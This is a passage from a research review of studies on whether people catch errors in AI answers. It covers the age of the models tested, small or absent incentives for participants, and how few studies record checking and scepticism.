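All these trials used old models. Bean's included GPT-4o, and Villavicencio's, published in June 2026, used the smaller GPT-4o mini. Their age matters more for live conversations, where a newer model might ask for the missing fact, than for tests in which researchers plant the errors themselves, because a wrong digit is the same whichever model wrote it.

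Participants also often have little financial reason to find errors. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI, published up to late 2023. Of the 88 that described their pay, 41 offered a flat fee with no bonus, according to the text, though the paper's other counts imply 36. Either way, at least four in ten paid participants the same whether or not they found an error. Bonuses, where offered, tend to be small; Bo's participants earned an average bonus of 7 cents.

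Few studies record what people think or do between seeing an answer and accepting it. Blanchard's review classes all 18 studies it lists as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining scepticism. When a protection fails in the other studies, it is hard to know whether people felt no doubt, didn't check, or checked and still missed the error, and each of these failures calls for a different remedy.

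Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such measurement matters more as models improve, because the remaining errors will be more convincing. In arithmetic, the remaining errors are also likely to shift from slips toward wrong methods or inputs, which few trials score separately. Beck and colleagues' emissions test did separate misread numbers from broken counting rules, but more than half of the scored figures were wrong, so it can't show how many errors of either kind people would catch if errors were rare.
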